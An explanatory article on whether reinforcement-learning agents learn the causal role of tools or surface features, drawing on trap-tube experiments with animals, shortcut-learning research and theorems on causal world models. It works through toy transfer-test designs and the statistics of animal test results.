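# Do reinforcement-learning agents learn tool use or surface features? Tests by perceptual, structural and symbolic transfer

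## Tools, learning agents and the question a transfer test asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward when it does well, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that led to rewards. Researchers have used this method to train agents to use tools, from a stick in a simulated maze to a web search that a language model can call. Success on such a task does not show what the agent has learned. An agent that pushes food out of a tube with a stick may have learned what the stick does to the food, or only that moving to the right when near a red square earns a reward. As long as the red square stays where it was during training, an agent that has learned either one will get the food and earn the same score.

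A transfer test is meant to distinguish between rival explanations of what an agent has learned. After training, the experimenter changes the task in a way for which the explanations predict different behaviour. For instance, the experimenter might move the red square but leave the stick and the food where they were. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, devised such tests for monkeys, apes and crows well before anyone ran them on software, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

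### Agents, policies and shortcuts

In the scheme that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, an agent interacts with an environment one step at a time. At each step the agent takes in an observation, and its policy, the learned rule for acting, picks an action; the environment changes in response and returns a new observation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to a state that ends it, after which the next attempt begins afresh. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

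V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s is the state of the environment, a is the action, the subscript counts steps, and E is the average over random outcomes. The sum contains no term for why an action was rewarded. If "push the food with the stick" and "move right near the red square" produce the same movements in every training episode, they have the same V, and reward alone cannot favor either. Which one the agent learns then depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn.

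The standard check for memorisation in machine learning is to train a system on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. For agents, a collection of environments takes the place of the data. Murphy's example is a video game that generates each level at random, so that the agent has to cope with a whole family of levels rather than fit itself to one. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews this field; "zero-shot" means that the agent meets the new situation with no further training.

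Unseen examples are not enough, though, if they follow the same patterns as the training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When stars and moons appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape, size and location all fit the training set and the ordinary test set, so only a test set that differs systematically from both can separate them.

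Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes the ordinary test but fails a systematically different one. In agents, shortcuts rely on surface features. A surface feature is a property, such as a colour, position or name, that accompanies success in training without causing it. A policy that relies on one is a shortcut if it fails when the feature no longer accompanies the cause of success. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story, based on a colleague's recollection rather than a published experiment, about rats that seemed to tell maze walls apart by colour but were smelling the paint.

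Work on robots has put the idea into a formula. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), u is the feature that ought to decide the action, such as the shape and pose of an object to pick up, and v is a surface feature, such as a background texture that always came with that object in training. A policy free of the shortcut meets the condition

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

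In other words, changing the background does not change the probability of any action for a given shape and pose. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests this kind of invariance in robots that follow verbal instructions. In training, each instruction was paired with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test recombines instructions and cues, then counts how often the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training. This count is more informative than a failure rate because a robot can fail for many reasons, while attempting the cue's task suggests that the robot is following the cue.

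It is less clear how readily agents learn shortcuts. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probably overstates the case in saying that standard agents exploit any feature that correlates with reward. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues got a language-model agent to run needless web searches on maths problems using a tag that had accompanied search in training, but similar tags had little effect for a tool the agent had not learned to use well.

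### What counts as a tool

*Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) adapts a classic animal experiment for reinforcement-learning agents. It takes its definition of tool use from *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use* (St. Amant and Horton, 2007), which defines it as "the exertion of control over a freely manipulable external object" with one of two goals. One goal is to alter the physical properties of a target through "a dynamic mechanical interaction". The target can be another object, a substance, a surface, another organism or the user's own body. The other goal is to mediate the flow of information between the user and its surroundings, as a gorilla does when it tests the depth of water with a stick.

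Most of the wording addresses borderline cases that St. Amant and Horton thought Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition, the standard at the time, handled badly. Beck required the tool to be an unattached object, so a bird that swings a hook on an anchored string to catch a bucket would not be using a tool, even though it controls the hook freely. He also counted changes in the "condition" of a thing, so on a literal reading a chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat would be a tool user. The new definition excludes this case by requiring a dynamic interaction. Its requirement of a goal distinguishes a wasp that pounds soil flat with a pebble from a chimpanzee that flattens the soil by accident while pounding a nut on it. A drawback is that a chimpanzee that stacks boxes and climbs them to reach fruit no longer counts as a tool user, though Beck considered it one.

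St. Amant and Horton's definition was never generally accepted. Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, find no consensus on any definition and name the one that Shumaker, Walkup and Beck published in 2011 as the main point of reference. In *On animals and tools* (2012), an Oxford University Press blog post, St. Amant acknowledges that the 2011 definition supersedes his own. The disagreement matters little for transfer tests, because Dani and Ramsey find the same pattern in both the classical definitions and the 2011 one, in which a user acts on a tool and thereby affects a target. The tests are about the tool relationship, which is the causal link by which moving or calling the tool changes the target. "Calling" stretches the original sense of tool use, since a web search can't be held in the hand, but the information clause in St. Amant and Horton's definition gives the extension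 some support.

Behaviour can fit the definition even if the learner has not learned that link. An observer has to infer the goal from what the tool user does. On the base task (the task as the agent first learned it), an agent that pushes the stick right whenever red is in view will look exactly like one that has learned how sticks move food. Tool use in the wild doesn't reliably show that an animal has learned the link either. Dani and Ramsey cite an experiment in which finches that use tools did no better on physical problems than finches that do not.

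### The trap tube

Wenke and colleagues adapted the trap-tube task. In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave this task to four capuchin monkeys that could already push a reward out of a plain tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole and a small trap. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, describe the tube as transparent, with the trap at its centre. The reward lies inside, next to the trap and out of reach, and the subject gets a stick slightly thinner than the tube.

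The outcome depends on which end the stick enters. If the reward lies just to the left of the trap, a stick inserted from the left end pushes it right, into the trap, where it is lost. A stick inserted from the right end passes over the trap and pushes the reward out on the left.

Several rules produce that winning move. An animal might have learned that food falls into holes, and push it away from the hole. It might ignore the hole and insert the stick at whichever end is farther from the food. Or it might use the right-hand end out of habit. If the experimenter switches the food between the two sides of the trap from trial to trial, the right-hand habit fails half the time. The other two rules lead to the same choice on every trial, because when the trap is in the middle, the end farther from the food is always the correct one. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension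 of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, therefore ran a second experiment to check for such a distance rule.

### Three ways of knowing a trap

Seed and colleagues wanted a more precise question than whether an animal understood the trap. The psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli had distinguished knowledge of how things look, which animals share with people, from abstract reasoning about relations, which in their view only people have. Seed and colleagues object that this distinction groups unlike things together. On the perceptual side, it groups knowing that a solid object cannot pass through a barrier with knowing that food tends to be near something of a certain colour. On the abstract side, it groups knowledge of physical properties such as weight with words. They propose three kinds of knowledge instead, and illustrate them with a trap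 box, which is related to the trap tube. In the box, the subject moves food along a shelf and away from a trap.

Perceptual knowledge links the look of the box to a response that led to a reward. The learner treats the trap as a horizontal line and moves the food away from it. Such knowledge should transfer only to boxes that look similar. A learner that knows the line only by sight should fail in the dark, even if it could feel its way around the box. It should also keep avoiding the line when there is no reason to, such as when the experimenter puts the line above the shelf or makes it too small or too flimsy to trap food.

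A learner with structural knowledge has learned that the line is a solid barrier that food cannot get through. A new colour or texture, or a switch from sight to touch, should then make little difference as long as the causal logic of the box is intact. A box that looks the same but breaks that logic should make the learner perform worse, because what it knows about barriers now interferes.

Symbolic knowledge becomes relevant when the experimenter covers the box and sticks a blue line on the cover where the trap is. The line can't block anything, but it stands for a barrier, as arbitrarily as a word stands for its meaning. A symbolic solution could in principle transfer furthest, even to problems that neither look like the original box nor share its structure. It is also harder for the learner, who has to disregard the sticker as a physical object to use what it stands for. The psychologist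 Judy DeLoache calls this dual representation.

Seed and colleagues point out that a learner can solve the covered box with perceptual knowledge, by treating the blue line as one more thing to move food away from rather than as a symbol. They suggest making the cue more conspicuous, which should help a learner that relies on appearance and hinder one that uses the cue as a symbol, because a striking object draws attention away from its meaning. They add that an animal can have more than one of the three kinds of knowledge, and that one that knows what barriers do may still fall back on appearances when a task becomes harder to see or handle. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence that an animal lacks structural knowledge.

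### The same names for different things

Wenke and colleagues cite this framework and keep its three names, but they use the names for something else. Seed and colleagues name kinds of knowledge, which a learner has or lacks. Wenke and colleagues name changes that an experimenter makes to a simulated trap tube, in which every object is one or more coloured cells on a grid. It helps to have plain words for the changes themselves:

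- A layout change moves, turns or resizes objects and leaves their look and function alone.
- An appearance change makes objects look different while they work as before.
- A causal-role change gives a familiar-looking object a different function.
- A label change replaces or swaps the arbitrary sign that stands for an object or tool: a sticker, a colour code, a name.

| Name | What the learner knows, in Seed and colleagues | Changes this knowledge should survive | What the experimenter changes, in Wenke and colleagues | Plain term for that change |
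|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The trap is a horizontal line | Layout change, if the line still looks the same | Positions, orientations and the size of the tube | Layout change |
| Structural | The trap is a solid barrier | Layout change and appearance change | Colours of the tool, trap, tube, exit and ground | Appearance change |
| Symbolic | A blue line stands for a solid barrier | Label change, once the learner knows what the new sign stands for | The tool trades looks with another object | Label change, which here is also a causal-role change |

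The two uses of "structural" agree fairly well. A policy that depends on particular colours should fail when the colours change, so recolouring the grid is a reasonable test of what Seed and colleagues call structural knowledge.

The "symbolic" test does not fit the original framework, because an agent could pass it without using anything as a symbol. The sticker on the covered box does nothing itself but stands for something that does. In the grid, the cell that now looks like a trap is the tool itself, and the agent can drag it. The agent can recognise the tool only by its colour, so swapping the colours swaps the labels. But to an agent that has learned what each colour does, the swap also gives a familiar object a new function. The test therefore puts appearance in conflict with function, which is how one would separate perceptual from structural knowledge in the original framework.

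The term "perceptual" also needs careful interpretation, because an agent that has memorised a route to the food will fail when the tube moves, whether or not it could recognise a trap by sight.

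## Theory: what a transfer test can and cannot show

A transfer test is useful only if the experimenter has worked out what each rival explanation predicts. A toy version of the trap tube is small enough that we can work out these predictions by hand.

### Four policies with a perfect score

A tube lies across a small grid, with food in its middle cell. A red trap at the left end removes whatever reaches it, and a green exit at the right end lets things out. A stick lies on the grid below the tube, and an agent can move the food only by pushing it left or right with the stick. The card above the trap shows a cross, and the card above the exit shows a circle. At the start of each episode, one pebble rolls into the trap and vanishes, and another rolls out through the exit, so an agent can see what each end does, whatever its colour.

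Training always uses this one scene. At least four policies get the food out every time:

- The move sequence repeats the same steps whatever is in view: down two cells, pick up the stick, up two cells, push right twice.
- The position rule finds the stick and pushes the food to the right-hand end.
- The colour rule finds the stick and pushes the food to the green end.
- The causal-role rule finds the stick and pushes the food to the end that let its pebble out.

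The table gives the result for each policy after six changes, on the assumption that the agent makes no slips.

| What the experimenter changes | Kind of change | Move sequence | Position rule | Colour rule | Causal-role rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stick lies somewhere else | Layout | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The whole tube is mirrored, with its colours and cards | Layout | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
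| The ends are yellow and purple | Appearance | Passes | Passes | Guesses | Passes |
| The trap is green and the exit red | Appearance | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The red end lets things out and the green end swallows them | Causal role | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The two cards trade places | Label | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The move sequence fails when the stick is moved, both the move sequence and the position rule fail when the tube is mirrored, and the colour rule fails when red and green are swapped. If these four policies are the only candidates, these three tests are enough to identify the agent's policy. Swapping the cards does not distinguish between the four, because none of them uses the cards and passing a test is evidence only against policies that would have failed it. The card swap would detect a fifth policy that pushes the food towards the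 circle.

### Why a conflict test is stronger

Painting the ends yellow and purple is a neutral change. It removes the familiar colours and gives the agent no new reason to go either way. An agent with the colour rule has to guess, and gets the food half the time. Swapping red and green is a conflict test, because colour and function now indicate opposite actions. The same agent will push the food into the trap on every trial.

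Suppose that every agent slips on 5 percent of trials. After the neutral change, an agent with the causal-role rule succeeds on 95 percent of trials and an agent with the colour rule succeeds on 50 percent, so a single success is 1.9 times as likely under the causal-role rule. After the colour swap, the rates are 95 percent and 5 percent, so a single success is 19 times as likely. One success on a conflict trial therefore provides as much evidence as between four and five successes on neutral trials. This comparison assumes that the agent with the colour rule guesses when it sees no green. If it falls back on the position rule instead, it will do as well on the neutral trials as an agent with the causal-role rule, and no number of neutral trials will distinguish the two.

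Errors in a conflict test are also easier to interpret. An agent might fail with yellow and purple ends because the unfamiliar colours disrupt its vision, but disrupted vision is a poor explanation when an agent in a conflict test consistently pushes the food to the green end.

An agent that has not learned the cause can still pass tests that set only one surface feature against the cause. Suppose its policy is to push the food to whichever end has at least two of three cues: green paint, the circle, and the pebble that came out. It passes the mirrored tube, the colour swap and the card swap, since at least two cues still mark the exit in each. It fails the causal-role change, in which the two ends exchange functions, because the paint and the circle now both mark the end where food is lost. The causal-role change is the strongest test in the table because it sets every surface feature against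 the cause at once. The two-trap designs that psychologists have used with animals follow the same logic.

An agent could pass even this test by pushing the food towards whichever pebble is still in view. The experimenter can rule that out by removing the pebble once it has left the tube, but a critic can then propose another rule.

Animal psychologists, too, have revised theories to fit results that the theories could not explain. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, describe one case, backward blocking. Rats first get a reward after a light and a tone together, then after the light alone. Afterwards they respond less to the tone, although the tone was absent from the second stage. Traditional associative theories, in which the link between a cue and a reward changes only when the cue is present, could not explain this. Their defenders revised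 them until it was unclear whether they were still associative. The experiment ruled out particular learning rules but did not settle what "causal understanding" means. Under one demanding definition that Torresan and Baltieri cite, an organism understands a causal relation only if it can see or posit a force that mediates between two events. An agent could follow the causal-role rule perfectly in the toy tube and still not meet that standard.

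### Swapping looks and swapping functions

Painting the trap green and the exit red seems a different experiment from making the red end let things out and the green end swallow them. Leave the cards aside for a moment and write out the scenes:

- Training: red trap on the left, green exit on the right.
- After swapping looks: green trap on the left, red exit on the right.
- After swapping functions: red exit on the left, green trap on the right.

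The two changed scenes are mirror images of each other, and both contain a green trap and a red exit. They differ only in the position of the exit, so the position rule passes after one change and fails after the other. If the experimenter also mirrors half of the test scenes at random, this difference disappears and the two experiments consist of the same scenes.

The same is true of any closed gridworld in which objects have only a colour, a place and a function, such as the one in Wenke and colleagues' symbolic test. In these worlds, "the trap is now green" and "green things are now traps" describe the same change.

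The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when the agent can recognise an object by something other than its label. In the toy tube, the coloured cards are the labels. If the experimenter swaps only the cards, the end that was red still traps objects and the end that was green still lets them out, so an agent that has learned what the ends do can ignore the cards. If the experimenter swaps the functions but leaves the cards in place, what the agent learned about red and green is now wrong. To test labels separately from functions, a researcher therefore has to build an environment in which the two can vary independently.

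### What one training scene leaves open

In the training scene, the exit was at the right-hand end, which was also the green end and the one with the circle. The agent would therefore earn the same reward whichever of these four features it relied on, however long it practised.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general model. They split what the agent observes into two parts:

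o = h(f(s), g(s))

Here s is the true state of the world, such as where the objects are. The function f gives the features that stay the same in every level of a game, and g gives those that change between levels, such as background textures. The function h combines the two into one observation. Observational overfitting means the agent learns to rely on the features from g.

For a simple control task with a linear policy, they could write down the policies that are equally good when there is only one training level. Each is a blend:

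action = α × (the right action, read from f) + (1 − α) × (the right action, read from g)

In that level both parts give the right action, so every value of α earns the same score. At α = 1 the agent uses only features that carry over to the next level, and at α = 0 it uses only features that do not. Song and colleagues also proved that in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot remove the part that depends on g, so some overfitting is unavoidable.

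As an example from a real game, they trained an agent on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded it for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most affected its choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent advances, and background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are modest, so the scoreboard was at most part of what limited the agents' scores on unseen levels.

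Varied training helps because it makes it harder for policies to rely on surface features. In another experiment, Song and colleagues showed networks only the g part, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. One network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and another, with more layers, could not memorise even two. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

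In the toy tube, mirroring half of the training scenes would cut the position rule's score to 50 percent, so training would discourage the agent from using it. It would also change what success on a mirrored test means. If the agent later succeeded on a longer mirrored tube, it would have transferred to a new example of a change it had already seen in training, not to a new type of change.

### When success at first sight is impossible

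Everything in the table depends on the pebbles. Suppose the experimenter removes them along with the cards, paints the two ends in new random colours in every episode, and mirrors the tube half the time. Nothing visible before the first push now shows which end is the trap. If the episode ends with that push, no policy can get the food out more than half the time, even if the agent knows everything about traps and exits. We therefore cannot infer anything about what the agent has learned from a score of 50 percent.

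Now suppose the food returns to the middle after a wrong push, and the agent loses one point. An agent with memory makes at most one wrong push per episode, and half a wrong push on average. An agent without memory that always pushes left will get stuck forever in half the episodes. It would do better to choose at random, which would lead to one wrong push per episode on average. These agents may have learned the same thing about sticks and food, yet their scores differ widely.

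Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that this is a general problem. Limited training leaves an agent uncertain which of many possible environments it will meet, even if each environment hides nothing. They call the resulting task an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a task in which the agent cannot see everything that matters, and in an epistemic POMDP the hidden part is the identity of the environment. At the start of each episode, chance picks one environment from those that fit what the agent saw in training, and the agent does not learn which. The score of a policy π is

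J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

where D is the evidence from training, M is a possible environment, J_M(π) is the expected total reward of the policy in M, and E is the average over the possible environments. If the probabilities assigned to the environments are right, this is exactly the expected score at test time.

The best policy for such a task usually needs a memory, because early events in an episode are evidence about the environment. Without a memory, the best policy is often partly random. The best policy may even take actions that are not the best in any of the possible environments. For example, if the toy agent had a spare pebble, using it to test one end would waste a step if the agent could already tell which end was the trap, but the test is worth the step if it cannot.

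In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong guess and kept guessing until it was right. An agent trained with a standard algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), did well on the training pictures, but when it misjudged a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Two variants had the same training score but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a miss, and the other tried the answers in order of confidence. The researchers also worked out the best policy for an agent without memory, which is to pick each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If such an agent is 90 percent sure that one end of the tube is the right one, it should therefore try the other end a quarter of the time.

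Standard training does not encourage this behaviour, because an agent that can memorise each training scene only loses reward by exploring. To address this, Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and combined them so as to keep any action favoured by at least one of them. This method beat a standard algorithm on unseen levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth.

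A failure after random recolouring thus has at least three explanations. The agent may never have learned the tool relationship, it may not have tried both ends, or it may have tried them and not retained the result. One way to tell these apart is to give the agent a separate period for exploring. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did this in an abstract task with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The agent first had enough steps to set each variable and watch the others, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. It learned by imitating an expert's recorded actions rather than by trial and error.

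In training, the researchers never let D influence E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the agent still earned close to the maximum reward. A simpler rule, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value, could also have done fairly well, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with the optimal ones and with those of several such rules. The optimal choices matched best. In a second task, only five of the ten variables mattered in any episode. The researchers scored the exploration itself and found that the agent could pick the right variables to test in combinations held out of training. The agent's network did not change during these tests, so the result counts as zero-shot, although the agent learned a good deal within each episode.

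### Manipulating the scene or watching the agent

Changing the scene can reveal things about an agent that longer observation cannot. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) show this with a T-shaped maze that has a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the end of one arm. They trained agent A only on mazes in which the floor type always predicted which arm held the pill, and agent B on every combination of floor type and pill location.

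| What the researchers did | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Left the maze as it was in A's training: share of runs that reached the pill | About 99% | Over 99% |
| Set the pill's place independently of the floor: share that reached the pill | 47–54% | Over 99% |
| Set the floor independently of the pill: share that went to the arm that went with it in A's training | About 99% | About 50% |

In causal notation, the first row estimates P(T | R), the probability of taking an arm T when the reward happens to be at R. The second row estimates P(T | do(R)), where "do" means that the experimenter put the reward there. To get from one to the other, the researchers averaged over floor types F:

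P(T | do(R)) = Σ P(T | F, R) × P(F)

In undisturbed runs, one type of floor never occurs with the pill on the left, so the sum contains a term with no data, however many runs the observer records. The observer can get that data only by building a maze with that floor and the pill on the left.

Another of their experiments shows how an agent can seem to have a memory. A patch of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor marked which way to turn at the far end. An agent with no internal memory turned the right way in at least 97 percent of runs by walking along the wall on the correct side. When the researchers pushed it to the other wall, its success rate fell to 11 percent with one cue and under 1 percent with the other. An agent with an internal memory crossed back and succeeded in over 99 percent of runs.

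The result of a transfer test also depends on the manipulation chosen. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room, where it succeeded 96.5 percent of the time. When the reward was in the west, east or north, the success rate fell to 71, 51 and 23 percent respectively. An average over the whole room would have hidden these differences.

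A manipulation can show that an agent is not using the intended feature without showing which feature it is using. Moving the pill revealed that agent A was not following it, but the researchers needed another hypothesis and another manipulation to find that A was following the floor. They had built the maze and knew where to look. They acknowledge that in a richer scene, finding the feature responsible can be much harder than finding that something is wrong.

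### What perfect robustness would prove

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The paper defines a causal model as a graph of which variables directly influence which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Such a model predicts what will happen when someone intervenes to set a variable's value.

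The theorem covers local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. For example, a local intervention might paint an end green or move an object two cells along. The theorem also covers mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention or mixture it faces, which makes its task easier. It would therefore need at least the same knowledge if it had to work out the change itself. Its regret, δ, is the gap between its expected reward and the best possible expected reward.

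If regret is zero for every mixture of local interventions, then in almost all environments the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the reward. If regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

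The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would not need to know anything about it. The second is that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine the reward. Classifying a picture, for example, meets the second assumption.

A bet on the toy tube shows how the proof works. The agent bets on whether the right-hand end is open or blocked, without seeing that end or touching the tube, and wins one point if it is correct. The end is open in 80 percent of episodes. The builder paints open ends green and blocked ends red, so colour always matches function, but the paint does not affect whether an end is open.

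The experimenter now steps in. With probability q, the experimenter repaints the right-hand end green; otherwise, the experimenter blocks it. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Call p the probability that an end repainted green is open. A bet on "open" wins with probability qp and a bet on "blocked" with probability 1 − qp. The better bet therefore changes at

q = 1 / (2p)

The experimenter varies q and notes the value at which the agent switches. If it switches at 0.625, then p = 0.8. If it switches at 0.625 again when the test is repeated with red paint, the experimenter can infer from its choices that paint makes no difference. An agent that treated green paint as the cause would switch at 0.5 with green paint and never bet on "open" after red paint, so it would lose points. The full proof extends this method to one variable after another, working backwards from the reward.

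Tool use violates the second assumption, because pushing the food changes the environment and the change determines the reward. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which, judging by its title, makes that extension.

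Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took another route. Their theorem allows actions to change the environment, and it requires competence at many goals in one environment instead of robustness to many changes. The environment must be finite, its rules must stay constant, the agent must see all of it, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, for goals made of up to n steps in sequence. Its policy then determines P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, to within

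√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a push with the stick moves the food 70 percent of the time. Both goals involve making many pushes, but one requires the food to move at most r times and the other requires it to move more than r times. Each goal begins with a different action, so the agent's first action shows which it has picked. The value of r at which its choice flips is close to the typical number of successful pushes, so it can be used to estimate P. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error in P of at most about 0.22 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101.

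The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely each outcome is, and the paper proves that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices. Even for agents with long-term goals, the theorem guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem. It covers what follows from an action, but not which of two simultaneous features causes the other. In the toy tube, an agent could achieve every goal in the training scene without learning whether the paint or the opening lets the food out. Both theorems also concern the information in a policy. As Richens and colleagues point out for theirs, the agent need not plan with a model that someone could extract from its policy.

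Experiments on tool use usually set one goal and make a few changes, which falls far short of what either theorem requires. In the toy tube, for example, just three features (which end lets things out, which is green and which has the circle) make eight possible scenes, and the agent trains on only one. There are 256 possible rules that assign "left" or "right" to each scene, and 128 of them are correct in the training scene. Each further scene the agent passes halves the number of remaining rules. The table contains four of the seven other scenes, so eight rules pass them all, but only one of these is right in all eight scenes. The other seven are contrived, and training may be very unlikely to produce them, but the test scores cannot rule them out. Dismissing them requires knowledge of how agents learn.

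## Experiments with animals and children

### The harmless trap

Visalberghi and Limongelli tested four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and only one learned to get food out of the trap tube reliably. To find out what it had learned, they turned the tube upside down. The trap was now above the food's path and could no longer catch it, but the monkey kept pushing the food away from the trap. A chimpanzee that later learned the task behaved similarly, putting the stick into the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials with the trap inverted. Researchers took such results as evidence that the animals had learned a rule about the trap's appearance or position and nothing about how the trap affects the food.

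Seed and colleagues explain why the inverted tube cannot support that conclusion. An animal that avoids a harmless trap still gets the food every time, so even one that knows exactly how traps work has no reason to drop the habit. The opposite result is also ambiguous. An animal that starts choosing ends at random may have noticed that the trap is harmless, or its rule may be too specific to apply to an upside-down trap.

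Adult humans show the same bias. In one experiment, ten undergraduates used a stick to push a sweet out of similar tubes. They saved the sweet from a working trap on all 50 trials where this was possible. With the traps inverted and the sweet off-centre, they put the stick into the end farther from the sweet on 36 of 40 trials. But they also did so on 16 of 20 trials in a tube with no trap, and when the sweet lay in the middle they used both ends about equally often. They were choosing the shortest way out, largely regardless of the harmless traps. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* (Miller, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) cites the human result as a warning against ranking one species below another before both have taken the same test.

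Moving the trap off-centre makes the test better because a distance rule then fails. If the trap is near the left end and the food lies just to its right, an animal that chooses the end farther from the food loses the reward. Visalberghi and Limongelli's successful capuchin kept using the far end and got the food on only 20 percent of such trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Of the two successful chimpanzees in the study by Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, one made a single error, on its first attempt, and the other made three errors in 30 trials. They may have known about traps all along, or they may have relied on distance until they learned something else from an error or two.

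### Two traps, four designs

*Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, 2006) describes a control in which an animal following the wrong rule would lose food. Rooks belong to the crow family and do not usually use tools in the wild. The new tube has two traps, and the bird chooses which way to pull the food. Each trap is an opening in the floor of the tube with a short shaft below it. If a black disc is at the bottom of the shaft, the trap works, and food falls in and stays there. If the disc is at the top, food slides across it. If there is no disc, food drops through and the bird can pick it up.

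| Design | The two traps | What else the experimenters changed | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disc at the bottom; disc at the top | Nothing | Towards the disc at the top, and out at the end |
| B | Disc at the bottom; no disc | Nothing | Towards the open shaft |
| C | Disc at the top; no disc | They plugged both ends of the tube | Away from the disc at the top |
| D | Disc at the top; no disc | They lowered the tube onto the shelf, so that nothing could be retrieved from below | Towards the disc at the top |

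The base task used designs A and B. Seven of the eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap in 30 to 140 trials, and a bird that had learned one design solved the other immediately. This transfer is weak evidence, because the disc at the bottom marks the wrong side in both designs.

Designs C and D remove the disc at the bottom. The rook has seen both of the remaining traps before and has never lost food in either. The plugs in C and the shelf in D are new, and they change where each trap leads. A bird that learned to avoid the disc at the bottom must now guess. One that learned in A to pull towards the disc at the top succeeds in D and loses the food in C. One that learned in B to pull towards the open shaft does the reverse. Because the disc at the top requires opposite responses in C and D, a bird with a fixed response to it cannot pass both tests.

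Each of the seven birds got 20 trials on each design. One bird passed both, and the other six performed at chance on both, as one would expect if they had been avoiding the disc at the bottom.

### Could the seventh rook have been lucky?

A bird that guesses has a probability of one half of being right on each trial. Its probability of getting 15 or more right out of 20 is the number of ways to do so divided by the number of possible sequences:

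P(15 or more) = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

A score of 15 is a natural pass mark, since the probability of 14 or more is already 0.058. With seven birds there are seven chances for a fluke. The probability that at least one of them passes a given test by guessing is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁷ ≈ 0.14

so a single pass on design C alone would have meant little. If the experimenters had accepted a pass on either design, the figure would have been about 0.25. But the bird had to pass both, and the probability that at least one of seven guessing birds does that is

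1 − (1 − 0.0207²)⁷ ≈ 0.003

Guessing is therefore a poor explanation of the seventh rook's scores. Fast learning explains them better, because the bird saw the result of every pull, so the tests were not zero-shot. A bird that guessed for four trials and then made no more mistakes would score 18 on average. But the seventh rook would have had to learn one response to the disc in a few trials and the opposite response in a few more, after needing dozens for the base task. That seems unlikely, though experience with one trap problem may well speed up learning on the next.

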